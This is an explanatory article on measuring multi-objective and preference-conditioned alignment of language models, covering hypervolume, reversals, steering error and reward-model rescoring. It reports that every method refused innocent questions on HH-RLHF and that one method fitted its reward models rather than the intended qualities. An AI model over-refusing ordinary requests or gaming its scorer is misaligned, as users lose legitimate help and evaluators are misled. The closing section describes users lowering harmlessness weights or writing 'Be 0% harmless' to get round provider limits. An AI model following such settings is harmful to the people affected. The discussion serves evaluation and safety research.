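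The fourth premise, that one model can represent all the best policies, is doubtful for real networks. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues against weighted sums partly on the grounds that a network's rewards depend irregularly on its parameters. This can make the set of outcomes that one network achieves non-convex, even though the set for unrestricted policies is convex.

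Software can fill such gaps by drawing a preference-conditioned model's weights at random for each prompt. If it uses (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) otherwise, the average outcome lies halfway between the extremes. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) similarly describes alternating policies between episodes, and notes that the resulting mixture dominates the inward-curving part of a front. Each prompt again gets one extreme or the other at random, so this helps only people who care about averages.

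*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, identifies two problems in experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness. The *optimization gap* arises when the objectives' gradients conflict and the model's behaviour becomes fragmented across preferences. The *geometric gap* arises when weighted sums fail to recover non-convex regions of the trade-off. Fixing only one was not enough in the setting studied, so the paper evaluates a method that combines meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly, with a scalarization suited to the shape of the Pareto front.

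The gradients for different objectives can conflict. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a gradient of (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.5, 1) for harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gradient is (0.7, 0.2), and a small step along it makes harmlessness worse. A small step along (0.3, 1) would improve both. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adjusts the combined gradient to reduce such conflicts, and includes a proof that training converges to a point where no small step improves every objective, while respecting the user's weights.

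The convexity argument gives some reason to doubt that the geometric gap is a separate problem. When policies are random, unrestricted and judged by their averages, the front has no non-convex region for a weighted sum to miss. A measured front can still curve inwards if the network is too limited or training stopped too early. The KL penalty can also cause a slight dent, even with ideal training. In the example with β at 0.2, the best policy for equal weights averages 0.97 on both objectives, while a coin flip between the policies for the two extreme weights averages 1.00.

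Subtracting the KL penalty from each average reward removes this last cause, because a mixture's divergence is never larger than the average divergence of its parts. If a coin flip between two settings still dominates a setting between them, one of the two outer settings must have a higher penalised reward at the middle weights than the middle setting. The model has therefore not learned the best policy for those weights, even though the network can already represent a better one.

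## How control over several attributes is measured

A preference-conditioned model can disappoint in two ways. It can offer worse trade-offs than other models, or its responses can fail to follow the weights. Wang and colleagues, who developed Conditional Language Policy, therefore aim both to push the Pareto front outwards and to stretch it. Suppose that three models have these average scores out of 10, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

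| Weight on helpfulness | Narrow model | Wide model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8 | 1, 9 | 7, 7 |
| 0.25 | 7, 7 | 3, 8 | 7, 7 |
| 0.5 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 | 7, 7 |
| 0.75 | 7, 6 | 7, 4 | 7, 7 |
| 1 | 8, 6 | 9, 1 | 7, 7 |

The common measures give these results:

| Measure | Narrow | Wide | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 61 | 47 | 49 |
| Non-dominated settings | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Span (helpfulness, harmlessness) | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
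| Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average weighted reward | 7.25 | 7.30 | 7.00 |
| Worst-served preference | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Preference gap | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

*Hypervolume* is the area of all score pairs that at least one setting matches or beats, measured here from a reference point of (0, 0). For the narrow model, this area consists of three strips, 6 × 8, 1 × 7 and 1 × 6. The number of *non-dominated settings* is the number of distinct score pairs that no other setting of the same model dominates.

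The *span* is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average score, so it ignores the scores in between. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, a 2026 paper on sliders for attributes, instead fits a line to a judge's scores at seven requested levels and reports the slope. In the table, the slope for helpfulness is 1.6 points per unit of weight for the narrow model and 8 for the wide one.

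A *reversal* is a drop in an objective's average score when its weight rises to the next setting. The narrow model has one, because its helpfulness falls from 7 to 6 as the weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

The last three measures apply each setting's own weights to its scores. Lee and colleagues report the average of these weighted rewards, the lowest, and the *preference gap* between the highest and lowest.

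The fixed model has the best worst case, no preference gap, no reversals and a larger hypervolume than the wide model, but its user has no control. Lee and colleagues warn that a small preference gap can mean that the policy ignores the weights, a failure that is immediately visible in the span.

Hypervolume also does not depend on which weights produced which scores. If the wide model's scores were matched to the weights in the opposite order, its hypervolume and spans would stay the same, but every step would be a reversal for both objectives, and the average weighted reward would fall from 7.3 to 3.3.

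The ranking also depends on the reference point. Moving it from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) reverses the order of the two models, giving the wide model a hypervolume of 66 and the fixed model 64. Lee and colleagues place the point slightly below the lowest scores of all the methods they compare, so adding one low-scoring method can change every other method's hypervolume. Hypervolumes from different papers are generally not comparable.

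### Range and the quality of the front

The LambdaMix experiments of November 2026 include a clear case of a wide range with a worse front. On mathematics problems with Qwen3.6-27B, Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix, which mixes jointly trained adapters, with hierarchical experts, which route among adapters trained beforehand:

| Measure | LambdaMix | Hierarchical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy span | 0.483 | 0.767 |
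| Hypervolume | 0.8895 | 0.8233 |
| Non-dominated settings, of 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Accuracy reversals | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a span of 0.767 means the hierarchical experts solved less than a quarter of the problems at one of their settings. LambdaMix's accuracy ranged from 0.470 to 0.953, while its compliance with the formatting instructions fell from 0.978 to 0.745.

On Qwen3-4B, average helpfulness varied by 1.99 points with task arithmetic, compared with 0.79 for LambdaMix, but one of task arithmetic's 25 settings dominated all the others. Its coefficients need not sum to one, so much of this range probably came from changing how strongly the training was applied.

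Range and quality can also trade off within one method. When Wang and colleagues sampled training weights closer to the extremes, their models sometimes covered a wider range but had a slightly worse front.

Reversals, where an attribute's score falls as its weight rises, show whether the weights work in the intended direction. A sweep of eleven settings has ten steps, and scores in random order would fall at about five of them. With Qwen3.5-9B, PRISM had seven and five reversals on helpfulness and harmlessness respectively, MOC six and four, Panacea five and five, and LambdaMix one and none. Karouzos and Aletras reimplemented the competing methods themselves. MOC had followed the weights perfectly in its developers' two-objective tests, so the reimplementation may partly explain the difference. The count also treats a drop of 0.001 the same as a drop of 1.

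A sweep without reversals can still contain settings that don't change the scores. On the task of rewriting comments to hide personal details, LambdaMix with separately normalised rewards had no reversals on Qwen3.6-27B, but five of its eleven settings produced identical scores. Without that normalisation, all eleven settings produced different scores, but there were three reversals.

### Averages and single replies

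All these figures are averages over many prompts, and a user sees one reply at a time. In the LambdaMix tests on Qwen3.5-9B, harmlessness averaged over 1,354 prompts never moved in the wrong direction as its weight changed. But on the question about manipulation techniques in marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 as its weight dropped from 1 to 0.5, then rose to 7.8 when the weight reached 0. Helpfulness rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0 over the same steps.

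A user who chose equal weights therefore got the reply that scored lowest of the three under those weights. It scored 5.75, compared with 7.65 and 7.9 for the replies at the extremes. Counting reversals separately for each prompt would show how common such cases are.

*ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes by rotating activations, uses a measure called joint success rate. For each reply, it calculates the fraction of requested attributes that improve over the unsteered model's reply, then averages these fractions. The name is misleading because a reply can raise the rate without improving on every requested attribute. If the request is for more helpful, coherent and concise replies, and every reply becomes more helpful and coherent but none becomes more concise, the rate is 67%.

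### Whether a model learned the objective or its scorer

A good score is also weaker evidence when the reward model that produced it was used in training. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing responses on two dialogue datasets, using one new reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

MAESTRO, which trains on the weights where its policy performs worst, still had the outermost front on both datasets. The front for Rewards-in-Context, which learns from text labelled with reward scores, dropped well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning on both datasets. Lee and colleagues conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the reward models rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure.

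This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Reinforcement learning maximises the reward model's score directly, so one might expect it to exploit that model's errors even more. The KL penalty may have limited this, but no experiment separated the two effects. A new reward model is also only a partial check, because it can share errors with the old one.

On HH-RLHF, one of the two datasets, the new scores revealed that every method refused innocent questions, such as the one about yogurt. Under the new models, settings that weighted harmlessness heavily scored worse on both objectives, so half of the apparent Pareto front was not a trade-off. Lee and colleagues therefore regard the other dataset, BeaverTails, as the cleaner test.

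### When there is little to trade

A narrow span can also reflect objectives that barely conflict. Suppose an ideal model can choose among 100 replies, which two reward models rank on one objective each. A reply is non-dominated if no other reply ranks higher on both objectives. Only one reply is non-dominated if the two rankings are identical, about five are on average if the rankings are unrelated, and all 100 are if the rankings are exactly opposite.

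Lee and colleagues counted how often two reward models agree and also calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was −0.66 for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, but only −0.19 for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. The two summary objectives are thus nearly independent, so a narrow span on this task does not prove that a model fails to respond to its weights. A fair test compares the model with specialist models trained for the same weights.

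Which method was best on summaries also depended on the measure. Panacea, which inserts the preference weights into a single adapter, had the highest average weighted reward of the five methods (0.670). But it had the lowest hypervolume, the worst result for its worst-served preference (−0.62) and the largest preference gap (3.14).

The worst case and the gap depend on where each reward's scale starts, so adding a constant to one reward would change both figures without changing the summaries. A model that ignored the weights would also have the same worst case and gap if its summaries always averaged −0.62 on one objective and 2.52 on the other.

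### Requested and achieved levels

Target scores, unlike weights, allow researchers to measure how far a response misses the request. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat a text's attributes as coordinates. Let z₀ be the levels in the original text, z* the requested levels and ẑ the levels in the rewritten text. The *steering error* is the distance from ẑ to z*. They split it into a part e∥ along the requested direction and a part e⊥ at right angles to it:

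$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\|e_{\parallel}\|}{\|z^{*}-z_0\|},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\|e_{\perp}\|}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot relative to the size of the requested change. The second measure, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the share of the actual change that was perpendicular to the requested change.

In the table of invented scores, suppose a user has the wide model at its middle setting, which scores 5 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, and wants two more points of helpfulness with no change in harmlessness. The next setting scores 7 and 4. Helpfulness is right, so miscalibration is zero, but harmlessness is two points too low, so the steering error is 2 and the side effects are 2/√8, or 0.71. For the same request, the narrow model moves from (6, 7) to (7, 6). Its steering error is lower, at 1.41, and its side effects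 are also 0.71, but its miscalibration is 0.5. The fixed model has a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects, because its scores don't change.

When objectives conflict, improving a text on one may unavoidably change it on another. Chang and colleagues assume that the request is achievable, and chose four attributes that a program can measure and a writer can in principle change independently: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They asked models to change three at a time, using words such as "slightly" and "much" in the requests, and counted only errors large enough to put the result in a different category from the one these words imply.

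The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random levels. Its median side effect was 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Larger models and more detailed prompts gave better calibration but nearly as many side effects.

Models had more trouble with combinations that are rare in ordinary text. Llama 3.3's steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to make a text harder to read and more formal, or easier to read and less formal. The error rose to 0.535 when it was asked for harder but less formal text, or easier but more formal text.

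Chang and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with the steering error as a penalty. This test used only reading difficulty and formality, and usually requested a change in one of them. The average results were:

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
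| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The untrained model had few side effects partly because it copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases. Training on the full error ended the copying and made the requested changes much more accurate, but did not reduce side effects. Training on only one part of the error made the other part worse.

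The researchers also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes. They report that the gap in side effects between changes in the same direction and changes in opposite directions shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, and take this as a sign of more independent control. But the gap shrank mostly because side effects for changes in the same direction got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects for changes in opposite directions fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

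### Several requests in one prompt

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Tests from 2026 still find failures when a prompt makes several requests, although the most detailed results come from a small model. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) tests whether a four-billion-parameter model can satisfy three requests at once. With the scoring rules written in the prompt, the model met all three requests in 31.5% of descriptions. Adding two examples gave 29.4%, and fine-tuning gave 60.5%.

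With four prompted attempts, keeping the first that passed the rules, the success rate was 59.1%, so the model can often write a suitable description without further training. If each attempt had an independent 31.5% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 78% of the time. The actual rate is lower, probably because some combinations of image and request are much harder than others.

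The fine-tuned model still had side effects. Asking it for complex syntax lowered its compliance with the length limit by 11.75 percentage points on one set of images and 10.5 on another. Allowing two extra or missing words reduced these drops to 1.75 and 2.25 points, so most of the new failures were near misses. A pass rate alone would not distinguish these near misses from descriptions twice the requested length.

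Words are also an imprecise way to request a level. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tests how Claude Haiku turns vague words of degree into numbers. The model kept the broad order from weak to strong but largely lost finer distinctions. When the prompt included the current setting, that setting affected the result more than the choice of word did. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task.

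*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests one concept at a time and finds that specific requests are harder to satisfy than general ones. *RealControlBench* (2026) compares prompting with methods that change a model's internal activations, using three models and tasks that include reasoning and using software tools. Prompting was a strong baseline, and no method was best in every case. Some methods produced more of the desired behaviour but made the answers less accurate.

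Steering can have side effects on qualities that no one thought to include among the attributes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests for these effects by comparing steered and unsteered models on the same prompts, with separate measures for language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability.

### Letting users set harmlessness to zero

Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that when harmlessness is one of the weights, users could lower it and get more harmful responses. They recommend that developers test the available settings before release and restrict them where necessary. Wang and colleagues similarly call for vetting and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

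The simplest restriction is a minimum weight on harmlessness, but this does not guarantee a minimum level of harmlessness. With a minimum of 0.2, a one-point gain in helpfulness can still offset a loss of almost four points in harmlessness. The effect of changing the weights also depends on the model. Across LambdaMix's full range of weights, average harmlessness varied by 4.9 points on Olmo 3 7B but by only 0.3 on Qwen3-4B.

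The most harmful replies also don't always come from the lowest harmlessness weights. On the marketing question, the least harmless of the three replies came from equal weights, which almost any minimum would allow. Developers would have to check individual replies at every permitted setting, especially on dangerous prompts, and could then exclude settings based on those replies instead of the weights.

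Any such limit works only while the provider controls the input. Anyone who has LambdaMix's adapters can mix them in any proportion. If a model takes its preference weights from the prompt, a user may be able to add "Be 0% harmless" to the question, so the provider would also have to test whether the model follows that instruction.
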